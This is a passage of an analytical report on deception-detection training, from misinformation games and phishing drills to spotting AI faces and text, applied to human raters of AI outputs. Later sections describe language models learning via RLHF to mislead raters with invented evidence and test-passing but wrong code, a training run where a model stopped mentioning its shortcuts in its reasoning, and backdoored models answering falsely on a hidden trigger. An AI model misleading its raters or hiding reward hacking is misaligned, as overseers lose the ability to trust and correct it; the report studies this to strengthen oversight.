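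Leder and colleagues report that signal detection measures confirmed their findings. The table below gives the signal detection results that Seabrooke and colleagues list for players of the live game, and the averages from the 2023 reanalysis. All figures are effect sizes for the change after the game, and a negative number in the last column means people became more trusting.

| What people did | Change in discrimination | Shift towards distrust |
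|---|---|---|
| Played either game (2023 reanalysis) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Played Tetris or nothing (2023 reanalysis) | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Bad News without feedback (Experiment 4) | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Bad News with feedback (Experiment 4) | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Bad News with feedback (Experiment 5) | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Bad News with feedback (Experiment 6) | 0.19 | −0.10 |

In these trials, feedback seems to have prevented distrust more than it improved discrimination. This is uncertain because whether players in Experiment 4 received feedback depended on the week they played, and Experiments 5 and 6 had no comparison group. The headlines also matter, since Experiments 5 and 6 used the same game and feedback, but discrimination improved significantly only in Experiment 6.

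Larger reviews have not settled the dispute. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), including van der Linden, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that combines 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reports that inoculation and media literacy lessons made people readier to call information false without improving discrimination. In the same analysis, feedback had no significant effect on either measure. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without making them more suspicious, so some of the errors that training tries to correct may come from lack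 of effort.

The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the 33-experiment analysis rigorous but notes that all its data come from one extended research group. If that group's false headlines share obvious signs that real misinformation lacks, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and adding thousands of participants would not fix the problem. Stafford also cites an independent 2024 study which, like Graham and colleagues, found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. The case that these games improve discrimination remains weak until the designers' results hold up in other laboratories and with other headlines.

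### Phishing emails at a hospital system

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied this practice at UC San Diego Health, which sent ten such emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. The organization randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

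The lessons reduced the average failure rate by only about 2 percentage points. The rate varied far more with the choice of email, from 1% or 2% for some to more than 30% for others. An employer that happened to send the more convincing emails first would see clicks fall sharply even if the training did nothing. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before.

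One reason for the small effect is that few people took in a lesson. In a typical round about 10% of recipients clicked, and people completed fewer than 24% of the lessons, so only about 2% of recipients clicked and then finished one. People spent less than ten seconds on more than half of the lessons. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, which is again a drop of about 2 points if they would otherwise have clicked 10% of the time, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed more of the non-interactive lessons were, if anything, more likely to click later.

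Ho and colleagues describe a more favourable study by Siadati and colleagues, who analyzed eight months of similar training for 19,000 employees at another company and concluded that it helped people recognize persuasive phishing emails. But they did not randomly assign people to training, so they had to estimate the benefit with a statistical model. A 15-month study of 14,000 employees, which Ho and colleagues also cite, did have a randomized control group, and the trained employees failed more often than the untrained ones.

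Like lie accuracy, click rates on imitation phishing emails show only how people treat the fakes. Employees might click less because they recognize phishing or because they distrust all links, including those in genuine messages from colleagues. In a follow-up to the 15-month study, training reduced clicks slightly, but so did emails that only warned of consequences for failing. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from reminding people to be careful. In laboratory studies, training has made people more accurate at sorting phishing emails from legitimate ones, which is better evidence of discrimination than fewer clicks. However, studies that retested people found that the gains from security training disappeared within one to five months.

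### Faces that no camera photographed

Training has produced larger gains with AI-generated faces. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people and tested them on faces they had not seen in training. Every participant improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best performers made almost no mistakes. Participants' confidence also began to match their accuracy. A separate group took the test twice without training, and its results ruled out practice as the explanation.

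The training described in AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) drew attention to six qualities of a face: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. According to Scientific American, these differ between real and synthetic faces because an image generator composes a new face from patterns shared by the millions of images it learned from. Its faces therefore tend to be close to average and look a little too balanced and generic.

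Untrained people notice this difference but misread it, taking symmetry and good proportions as signs of a real person. Correcting that mistake can improve accuracy greatly, because someone who is right only 30% of the time could reach 70% by reversing every answer. People can't improve this way at detecting lies, because they are already slightly better than chance without training and most of the cues are weak.

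Extra suspicion probably does not explain the improvement, because answering "fake" more often does not help a person who is guessing on a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic faces. A University of Victoria team repeated the training online with new participants. The university's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that accuracy rose by nearly 30% in less than an hour.

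A shorter course achieved less. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested both ordinary people and super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) reports that 664 people took part and the training lasted five minutes. Halfacree's *Five Minutes of Training Can Boost Your Ability to Spot Deepfakes* quotes the researchers as saying that the training included feedback and helped both groups to a similar extent. According to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, super-recognizers scored 64% after training and ordinary participants 51%, so the ordinary participants improved only to about the level of guessing.

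### Readers who know how chatbots write

Some people have learned to recognize AI-written text without any course. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, had people label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority verdict of five frequent chatbot users was wrong about only one article. They did better than most of the automatic detectors tested, even when the researchers paraphrased the AI text or altered it to sound more human.

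Suspicion alone cannot produce a result like this, because a group that leaned towards answering "AI" would have misjudged many of the human-written articles. Five readers could achieve it if their errors were independent and each was right about 93% of the time. Real readers probably make some of the same mistakes, so each would probably have to be more accurate than that.

But the study compared people who already differed in experience, so it did not test training. These readers may have learned what AI text looks like through frequent use, or people who are good at noticing style may use chatbots more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign inexperienced people to write with a chatbot for several months and test them before and after. The readers said they relied heavily on particular words and also on subtler features of the writing. Someone could teach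 a list of those words in minutes, but nobody has shown that the list alone would make a beginner as accurate as these readers.

### What happens when the generators change

All the gains from training people to spot fake faces come from studies that used the StyleGAN family of generators. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3, which dates from 2021, and their participants tended to do worse than people in earlier studies that used older software. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people. In it, one of the researchers says that faces from the most advanced systems are harder to detect and that people remain too confident of spotting them.

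A course that teaches people to look for glitches, such as a sixth finger or mismatched earrings, is likely to go out of date first, because a software update can remove the glitch. Dawel and colleagues hope that their six qualities will stay useful for longer, because they reflect how generators learn rather than a particular error. But they have not yet tested the training on faces from other generators or established how long its benefits last. A fraudster can also produce hundreds of faces and pick the least symmetrical, so trained people may spot a smaller share of the faces criminals use than of typical synthetic faces.

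The articles in Russell and colleagues' study came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which newer models have since replaced. No published study appears to have tested similar readers on newer models' text. Such readers' skill could fade as the words that models use most change. They could also keep it current by writing with each new model and seeing its patterns every day, whereas someone who took a course in 2025 would know only the old patterns.

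### What the successes have in common

Training may work best when the fakes share a stable flaw and trainees learn which examples are fake. The successes with faces and AI text seem to fit this rule. Synthetic faces tend towards the average, AI texts share certain patterns of wording, and frequent chatbot users have seen many texts that they know a machine wrote. False headlines and phishing emails, however, come from many people who use different tricks.

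The evidence does not support the part about right answers. Hospital employees learned the right answer as soon as they clicked, but this helped them very little, though most of them also ignored the lesson. Feedback alone had only a small effect in lie detection, and the two sides of the misinformation dispute disagree about whether it helps there. People who judged alibis only by their detail improved without feedback.

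A shared flaw seems more important, but it does not guarantee success either. All the synthetic faces in Gray and colleagues' study came from one generator, yet ordinary participants did no better than guessing after training. No study has tested trained people on a later generator, so nobody has shown that the flaws are stable. The rule therefore fails as a general guide. The evidence shows only that the largest gains came in two cases, where the fakes came from one or a few generators and the tests used those same generators.

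### AI-made does not mean false

Even readers who could always recognize AI text could not tell from that alone which texts were false, because a chatbot can write an accurate summary and a person can write a dishonest one. A synthetic face is better evidence of deception when an account presents it as a photograph of its owner, but a company can also use one openly in an advertisement.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 articles are AI-written and that 10% of each kind are false. A reader who identifies and rejects every AI-written article will reject 50 of the 100 false articles and 450 of the 900 true ones, which is half of each and no better than tossing a coin. If 15% of the AI-written articles and 5% of the others were false, the same reader would reject 75 of the false articles and 425 of the true ones. Knowing an article's source would then help somewhat, but only because AI-written articles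 were more often false. It would not help people who rate AI outputs, because they already know that a machine wrote everything they read.

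## What does this imply for training people who rate AI outputs?

Teaching raters the warning signs of a misleading answer would probably help them little. It could even backfire, because developers use the ratings to train models, and a model can learn to drop whatever signs raters look for. Teaching raters to check answers looks more promising, if they get enough time to do it.

### How ratings shape a model

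Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's answers, or say which of two answers is better. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developes use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgments. They then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly.

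Nothing in this process compares an answer with the truth. If raters approve a misleading answer, the reward model learns to score similar answers highly, and the chatbot produces more of them. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose raters approve 30% of wrong answers that offer no evidence and 60% of wrong answers that offer convincing but invented evidence. Inventing evidence then doubles the chatbot's reward on questions it can't answer correctly.

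### Raters before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They describe their work as the first systematic study of the problem. Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive people. Wen and colleagues instead trained models with standard methods and measured how well people could judge the outputs.

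The researchers used two small language models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve assigned problems. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each of the first model's answers with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

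The researchers trained the reading model twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded each program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

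After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. The table shows how the raters' judgments changed.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved | All verdicts that were mistaken | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 0.4 → −0.5 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 0.4 → −0.2 |
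| Programming, simulated rater | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 0.9 → 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in wrongly approved answers as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases are both about 60%.

The d′ values are rough estimates from the other published figures. A hit is rejecting a wrong answer, and a false alarm is rejecting a correct one, so a negative value means that raters approved wrong answers more often than correct ones. I assumed that the models were right equally often before and after training, and that the wrong answers used for the first column were typical. On these assumptions, raters' approval of correct answers fell by about 9 points in the first reading experiment and hardly changed in the other two experiments. It would have risen if raters had simply become more trusting.

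Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. Raters used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds, compared with 540). The decline also wasn't limited to a few gullible people. Depending on the experiment, 71% to 90% of raters made more mistakes after the model was trained.

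The raters' comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes defended one option and then switched to the other, or quoted evidence unrelated to its answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but was clear enough for the rater to find the mistake.

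The experiment's long passages and short time limit probably made raters easy to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the text fragments that language models process), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Raters had only three minutes, so they had to rely partly on how good the argument sounded. The programming result also depends on ten raters and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger model might make fewer but subtler mistakes. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different for a company's raters today.

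Wen and colleagues also trained the models to give correct answers instead of answers that raters would approve. The models then became more accurate, and wrongful approvals rose much less. This suggests that rating errors caused most of the damage, so more accurate ratings should reduce it.

### Choosing raters by their scores

These raters already had some practice. Each applicant judged ten answers, and the researchers dropped people who did badly, which left 35 of 45 applicants for the reading task and 10 of 20 for programming. Those who remained were still easy to mislead, but every rater went through the same process, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

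Ten answers are too few to identify good judges reliably, as the search for wizards showed. Suppose half of all applicants judge 60% of answers correctly, the other half judge 75% correctly, and applicants must get seven out of ten right to pass. About 38% of the weaker group and 78% of the stronger group would pass. A third of the people hired would be weak judges, and selection would raise average accuracy only from 67.5% to about 70%. With 50 answers and a pass mark of 35, about 10% of the weaker group and 84% of the stronger group would pass, and the people hired would average about 73% accuracy.

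Selecting raters for an ability helps only if applicants differ in it. People differ very little in how well they detect ordinary lies, but they differ greatly in how well they know a programming language or a branch of medicine. For technical answers, a company may gain more by hiring people who know the subject than by looking for people who are good at spotting deception.

Screening can also favour suspicious people. If nearly every answer in the test is wrong, an applicant who rejects everything will score highly. Wen and colleagues sensibly removed raters from the reading task who blindly agreed with the model, but a company that removed only such people would end up with a more suspicious workforce. A company needs to score applicants' judgments of wrong answers separately from their judgments of correct ones.

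Scoring raters by how often they agree with their colleagues would favour people who share their colleagues' mistakes. In the programming study, two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program passed all its tests. Some companies might still prefer this method because it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

### Asking people to label deception

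Judging whether an answer is misleading is often harder than checking whether a program passes its tests, because an answer can contain only true statements and still leave out a fact that would change the reader's mind.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked 22 student volunteers to label this broader kind of deception. The students worked through two tutorials with definitions and instructions. Then, for each of 231 items, they saw the prompt, the model's answer and the reasoning the model wrote before answering. They labeled each item "deceptive", "non-deceptive" or "unclear", and rated how sure they were and how confident the answer sounded.

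The guidelines counted an answer as deceptive if it would leave the reader with a misleading or incorrect impression, whether through false or unsupported claims, important omissions or a one-sided presentation. They also told annotators not to guess at the model's intent, and that an incorrect answer is not necessarily deceptive. These instructions are hard to follow together, because an honest mistake about a medicine's dose also leaves the reader with an incorrect impression, and an annotator who can't consider intent has little basis for treating it differently from a lie.

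Asad and colleagues used the labels to check an AI monitor that had judged the same answers. The monitor flagged 88.9% of the answers that most annotators had called deceptive and about 11% of those they had called non-deceptive. It therefore agreed with the majority on about 89% of the items, which is high given that it used a different definition, which required evidence of an attempt to mislead. But this comparison left out the items labelled "unclear", which were probably the hardest, and it doesn't measure how often individual annotators agreed with each other.

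The published figures imply that about two-thirds of the labelled answers were deceptive. In a setting where only 5% of answers were deceptive, if the monitor's error rates stayed the same, people would judge just 29% of the answers it flagged to be deceptive.

Detailed instructions don't guarantee agreement, at least among AI judges. When four of them applied the same long set of rules to 600 answers, pairs of judges agreed on 70% to 90% of the labels. People might do better or worse, but a company would be unwise to assume that a written definition will make its raters consistent. Narrower questions, such as whether a quotation appears in the source or whether the answer omits a risk that the source mentions, should be easier to answer and to mark.

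### Why lessons in warning signs may fail

One reason for pessimism is that a sign of lying that works for one group of speakers often fails for another. Similarly, a list of signs based on one model's mistakes may not work for its successor. This is only an analogy, though, and models may behave more consistently than people do.

A plausible sign of deception can fail even before a model changes, and confidence is an example. Warning raters about confident answers sounds sensible, especially because confident deception seems to be persuasive. Asad and colleagues asked annotators which of two deceptive answers was more likely to influence them. In 37 of 47 choices (79%), they picked the answer that the model had said it could defend more firmly. The paired answers came from two versions of a model, so other differences may have contributed.

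But the annotators rated deceptive answers as sounding slightly less confident than non-deceptive ones, on average (7.4 versus 7.9 out of 10). Raters who rejected the most confident answers would probably have rejected a larger share of the non-deceptive answers than of the deceptive ones.

Teaching people signs of lying also tends to make them more suspicious, even when the signs are useless. Nothing suggests that raters would be an exception. The effect on a model depends on which answers the raters then reject.

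The third problem is that RLHF rewards a model for avoiding anything that raters dislike. Most lie-detection experiments have no close equivalent, because the speakers never learn how people judged them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are misleading, and that raters learn to reject any answer with a certain sign. The sign appears in 60% of the misleading answers and 10% of the sound ones, so raters reject 30 misleading answers and 95 sound ones, and approve the other 87.5%. If the model corrected all 50 misleading answers, and the sign then appeared in 10% of all answers, its approval would rise to 90%. If it corrected none of them but stopped showing the sign, its approval would rise to 100%. Dropping the sign would therefore raise approval five times as much as correcting every misleading answer, and raters could no longer use the sign to detect the misleading answers that remained.

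Wen and colleagues saw something like this in the programming task. Raters often looked first for lines that would crash on unusual input, such as code that reads past the end of a list. After RLHF, the model made fewer of these easily noticed mistakes, but its programs were hardly more likely to be correct.

Google observed a similar problem with the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from its production models, in which pressure against shortcuts (ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly) reached this reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model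 did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A supervisor who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure probably made it mention them less.

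The Google run shows that penalizing a visible sign of a behaviour can remove the sign faster than the behaviour, although it did not test human raters and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. This is a problem whenever hiding the sign is easier than improving the answer, but much less so when raters use a check that only a correct answer can pass.

### The cost of extra suspicion

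Suppose a rater judges 1,000 answers, 50 of them misleading, with a d′ of 1.28, which is higher than any of the estimates for Wen and colleagues' raters. The first row of the next table shows this rater's results before a course. The second row shows the results after a course that adds only suspicion, and the third shows them after a course that adds only skill, with the rater catching the same number of misleading answers.

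| Rater | Misleading answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course (d′ = 1.28, 10% false alarms) | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| More suspicious (d′ = 1.28, 25% false alarms) | 36 | 238 | 13% |
| More skilled (d′ = 1.89, 10% false alarms) | 36 | 95 | 28% |

The more suspicious rater catches 11 more misleading answers but rejects about 143 more sound ones, or between 12 and 13 for each extra catch. Overall accuracy falls from 88% to 75%, even though the rater is now almost unbiased as measured by the criterion c, which moves from 0.64 to 0.03. When 95% of answers are sound, a rater needs to lean towards approval to avoid rejecting many of them.

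What a model learns from these labels depends on which sound answers the rater rejects. If the false alarms are random, the extra suspicion does little harm. Approval falls from 90% to 75% for sound answers and from 50% to 27% for misleading ones, so the advantage of giving a sound answer grows from 40 percentage points to 48.

If raters have learned a list of signs, however, their false alarms are unlikely to be random, because they will reject the sound answers that show those signs. If they distrust hesitation, the model may learn to leave out honest doubts. If they distrust surprising claims, it may learn to repeat what raters already believe, even when the evidence contradicts it. Of the 274 answers that the suspicious rater rejects, 238 are sound, so a reward model trained on these verdicts would learn a good deal about which features make sound answers look wrong to raters.

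Suspicion is more useful if it leads to a check rather than an immediate rejection. Suppose a reliable check takes ten minutes. Checking the 120 answers that the original rater doubts would take 20 hours and find 25 misleading ones. Checking the suspicious rater's 274 would take about 46 hours and find 36, without rejecting any sound answers. A company could decide whether finding 11 more misleading answers is worth the extra 26 hours. Checking all 1,000 answers would find all 50 misleading ones but take about 167 hours.

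### What raters can do that lie detectors cannot

The best reason for optimism about training raters is that they may be able to check a model's answers. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies through evidence that turns up later. Raters can often look for such evidence immediately by opening a source, repeating a calculation or running a program. If they check thoroughly, a model can't easily win approval with a wrong answer.

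In Wen and colleagues' study, a single rater with three minutes and a persuasive argument to read was often wrong about the reading questions. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people could work out the right answers when they had enough time and pooled their judgments. Giving raters longer might improve their verdicts more than any lesson would.

Having the means to check is not enough, because these raters had the passage and could run the programs. They may have needed to learn how to use the passage and programs to check answers. A lesson for the reading task could teach raters to find each quotation in the passage and then read the text around it, since the model sometimes invented quotations and sometimes chose real ones selectively. Programmers could learn to test programs with very large numbers and long strings, which people in the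 pilot study rarely used. These lessons would not cover answers that nobody can check quickly, such as forecasts or advice that depends on private information.

Raters can also get much better feedback than police officers. A company can plant answers with known errors among the real ones and tell raters whether they were right as soon as they judge each one. This may not help much by itself, because feedback alone improved lie detection only slightly, though it helped more when combined with a lesson. Raters would also need to see some correct answers that look suspicious, or the feedback might teach them to reject more answers.

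Planted errors may also differ from the ones that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on programs from a model trained with RLHF. Human raters who practise only on deliberate errors could have the same trouble. Real mistakes by the current model, on questions with known answers, would make better practice material.

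A rater can also judge the same model hundreds of times, whereas a detective may meet a suspect only once or twice. This gives the rater a chance to learn patterns in the model's answers, much as frequent chatbot users have learned to recognize AI-written text. Raters can also put the same question to the model several times and compare the answers, or ask it about an answer it has given.

Asad and colleagues found that asking a model how likely its answer is to be true can provide information that the answer's tone does not. In tests where nobody had told the models to give false answers, two of the models generally gave their deceptive answers lower probabilities. If one deceptive and one non-deceptive answer were picked at random, the deceptive one would have the lower probability between 72% and 88% of the time, depending on the model and the test. A rater could use these probabilities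 to decide which answers to check first.

The method failed for some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as about 85% likely to be true. A model might also learn to report more confidence if developers penalized it based on these ratings.

Raters' knowledge of a model's habits goes out of date in the same way, and their own verdicts can speed this up by changing the model. A company could slow this down by keeping some raters' verdicts out of training and using them only to measure how often the model misleads people. The model would then get no direct reward for avoiding the signs that those raters notice. This protection would be incomplete, because the programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed tests that raters wrote after training had finished.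 Raters tend to think of similar tests, so a model that has learned to satisfy one group may also satisfy another.

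## How could a training programme for raters be tested?

Researchers could test a programme most clearly by randomly assigning raters to a real lesson, a placebo lesson or no lesson, and then having everyone judge answers that the researchers already know to be correct or incorrect. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for people who rate AI outputs. Researchers train their raters, but they usually check only whether people pass the course, which doesn't show that the course helped.

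### Six demands on a training study

Frank and Feeley, who found an average gain of 4 points, set six requirements for studies of lie-detection training, with police, judges, and customs and immigration officials in mind. The last column of the table is a proposal for adapting them to AI outputs.

| Demand | In lie detection | For people who rate AI outputs (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Use lies like those trainees meet at work | Use the answers, tools and time limits that raters have at work |
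| High stakes | Use lies that matter to the liar | Use answers from models trained to win approval, including errors that could do harm |
| Proper training | Teach valid cues, with enough time and practice | Teach checks that work on current models' answers |
| Proper testing | Use a sound test of lies and truths | Use sound and misleading answers, with the truth established beforehand |
| Generality across situations | Test other kinds of lies | Test models and tasks absent from the lessons |
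| Generality over time | Test again later | Test again after weeks, and after the model has changed |

The requirement that lies be told under high stakes is the hardest to adapt, because it depends on the liar fearing being caught. The closest equivalent for a model is probably the pressure of training. Errors that remain after a model is trained on people's approval can be harder to spot than errors someone planted, so a test should include both.

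Docan-Morgan (2007), in *Training Law Enforcement Officers to Detect Deception*, reports that Frank and Feeley wanted courses to last more than 50 minutes, with several sessions and practice in between. He also suggests setting a measurable goal beforehand, such as 70% accuracy. That goal would be useless for raters if 95% of answers were sound, because someone who approved everything would meet it. A better goal would be, for example, to catch 70% of misleading answers while rejecting no more than 10% of sound ones.

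Most of Hauch and colleagues' advice is about reporting. They want researchers to describe exactly what a course taught, how long it lasted, how large the classes were and whether a trainer was present. They also ask for random assignment, which ten of the 30 studies they reviewed did not confirm. Results for lies and truths should be reported separately, with the averages and spreads needed to measure bias. None of the before-and-after studies they found reported the correlation between people's first and second scores, so the reviewers could not combine these studies in a proper meta-analysis.

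### How researchers train raters now

Some recent projects trained their raters extensively. For *Q-Mirror* (2025), 50 doctoral students took a four-hour course before scoring science questions that a model had adapted to include images. They studied good and bad examples, practised on 20 items and compared their scores as a group, and they met again periodically to stay consistent. Annotators for *MedMeta* (2026), who scored models' conclusions about medical studies, practised on examples that showed the correct score and the reasons for it.

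Other projects add an exam. Expert annotators for *MENLO* (2025) had to score 80% on tests the researchers had already marked, and those who fell short were given more training. The pass mark in *Eye of Judgement* (2025) was a 0.7 match with reference answers. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators took a quiz on three stories experts had marked. The researchers then monitored how often annotators agreed with each other and how long they spent on each story, and had other people redo about 360 responses. *ORCA* (2026) describes a quiz, a workshop and a trial task, but for people building a benchmark rather than rating outputs.

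A pass mark can help keep out people who have misunderstood the task, but it can't show what the training achieved. These descriptions mention no untrained group, no placebo lesson and no later test on a different model. People can also pass the exam without acquiring the skill that matters. In the ten-week police course, Matsumoto and colleagues had officers reach at least 80% on the software's own tests of facial expressions, yet the officers judged only 62% of lies and truths correctly afterwards. A pass means even less if people can retake the exam. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of scoring at least eight out of ten on a first attempt, but a 76% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

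The reference answers in such exams often come from experts' opinions. That is reasonable for judging a story, but a persuasive wrong answer can fool experts too.

Many researchers describe no training. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. Only 22% of the papers reported any procedure for ensuring good annotations, such as training. Papers that gave the number of annotators typically had three, and none used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how large a sample a study needs. Some researchers may have trained their annotators without reporting it, but then readers can't learn from that training.

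Two studies have already used methods that could form part of a better test. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts reviewed an AI's scores for teaching videos after the researchers had replaced some with wrong ones. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. The researchers also measured how the experts treated correct scores, so an expert who distrusted every score would not have looked skilled. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the researchers divided raters into ten pools, one for each experiment, so that nobody took part in two conditions.

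The closest thing to a full trial is a study of false claims, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. One group learned which persuasion tactics are common in false claims, practised on three examples with feedback, and read a reminder that a persuasive tactic doesn't make a claim false. A second group read only the reminder, and a third had no briefing. Everyone then rated 20 claims drawn from a set of 280.

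The full briefing did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true claims from false ones (d = 0.15 compared with no briefing), but it helped with unfamiliar topics and did not make people more suspicious of true claims. An AI had written all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so some people may have been responding to differences in style. The researchers did not test how long any benefit lasted.

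### A proposed trial

The trial proposed here would combine these parts and add several that are missing. It would first randomly assign working raters to the three groups. The placebo lesson should be as long as the real one, with the same amount of practice and the same advice to be careful, but teach useless signs. In Levine's last placebo experiment, useless signs helped almost as much as real ones, so without this group the researchers could mistake the effect of closer attention for the effect of the course. They would have to confirm that the signs are useless in the answers they plan to use, and tell the placebo group the truth when the trial ends.

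Researchers should also test everyone they assign, including people who don't finish the lesson. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, 85% of people finished the briefings on persuasion tactics, compared with 92% in the other groups. If less motivated people leave the trained group, that group can look better without having learned anything.

The sound and misleading answers should come from the same models and cover the same kinds of question, so that raters can't succeed by recognizing a writing style. Researchers can check code with thorough hidden tests, and several experts could judge the other answers with no time limit and access to all the sources. Researchers should keep the answers the experts disagree on and report them separately, because dropping them would make the test easier than the raters' actual job.

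Each rater would take one test in which a realistic share of the answers are misleading and another in which 50% are. A company could estimate the realistic share by thoroughly checking a random sample of its model's answers. The 50% test measures ability efficiently, while the realistic one shows how much sound work a suspicious rater would reject. Raters should take the realistic test first, since the 50% test might make them more suspicious. They should not know the share in either test.

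Both tests should include models and tasks that the lessons did not cover. In *Producing deception detection expertise*, Blair, Levine and Vasquez (2015) showed 19 students videos of people saying whether they had cheated on an exam, and told the students the truth after each verdict. Over five sets of videos, the students' accuracy rose from about 69% to 89%. On a sixth set, about a mock robbery, it fell to 46%. Without that set, the students would have seemed to be getting better at detecting lies in general. The robbery videos may have been harder, and a trial with an untrained group could check for that.

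The researchers would test everyone again after about a month and after three months, using new answers. Gains from security training have faded within months, so a test on the day of the lesson can't show whether a company would have to repeat the lesson.

The last and most expensive step would be to train copies of one model on the ratings from each group, then measure how often each copy gives misleading answers. Raters from all three groups would judge the new answers without knowing which copy wrote them. This could show whether the model had learned to hide the signs that a lesson taught raters to look for. Each group would need more than one copy, because training runs can differ by chance. Researchers could split each group's raters into five teams and train a small model on each team's ratings, which would take 15 runs.

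### What to measure

The main measures would be the share of misleading answers that raters reject, the share of sound answers they approve, d′ and c. The researchers should choose one as the primary outcome before they start. In Guo and colleagues' study, the measure chosen in advance showed no significant benefit, but a secondary measure just reached significance (p = 0.047). Researchers free to choose afterwards could have reported a success.

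A realistic test of 100 answers may include only five misleading ones, and a rater may well catch them all, so researchers will often have to adjust the counts before calculating d′. A common correction, which *Represented but misread* (2026) applies to language models' judgments of who wrote a text, adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of misleading answers, and adjusts false alarms in the same way. Five hits out of five then count as 92%, but 50 out of 50 count as 99%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, catching every misleading answer gives a d′ of about 2.7 on the realistic test and 3.6 on a test with 50 misleading answers. Researchers should therefore compare the groups within each test rather than compare d′ between tests.

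The test should also record raters' confidence, because training in the Reid Technique made students more certain without making them more accurate. For each answer, the rating software could log whether the rater opened the source or ran the program, because people can believe they are using a lesson when they aren't, as the detectives in Vrij and colleagues' workshop did.

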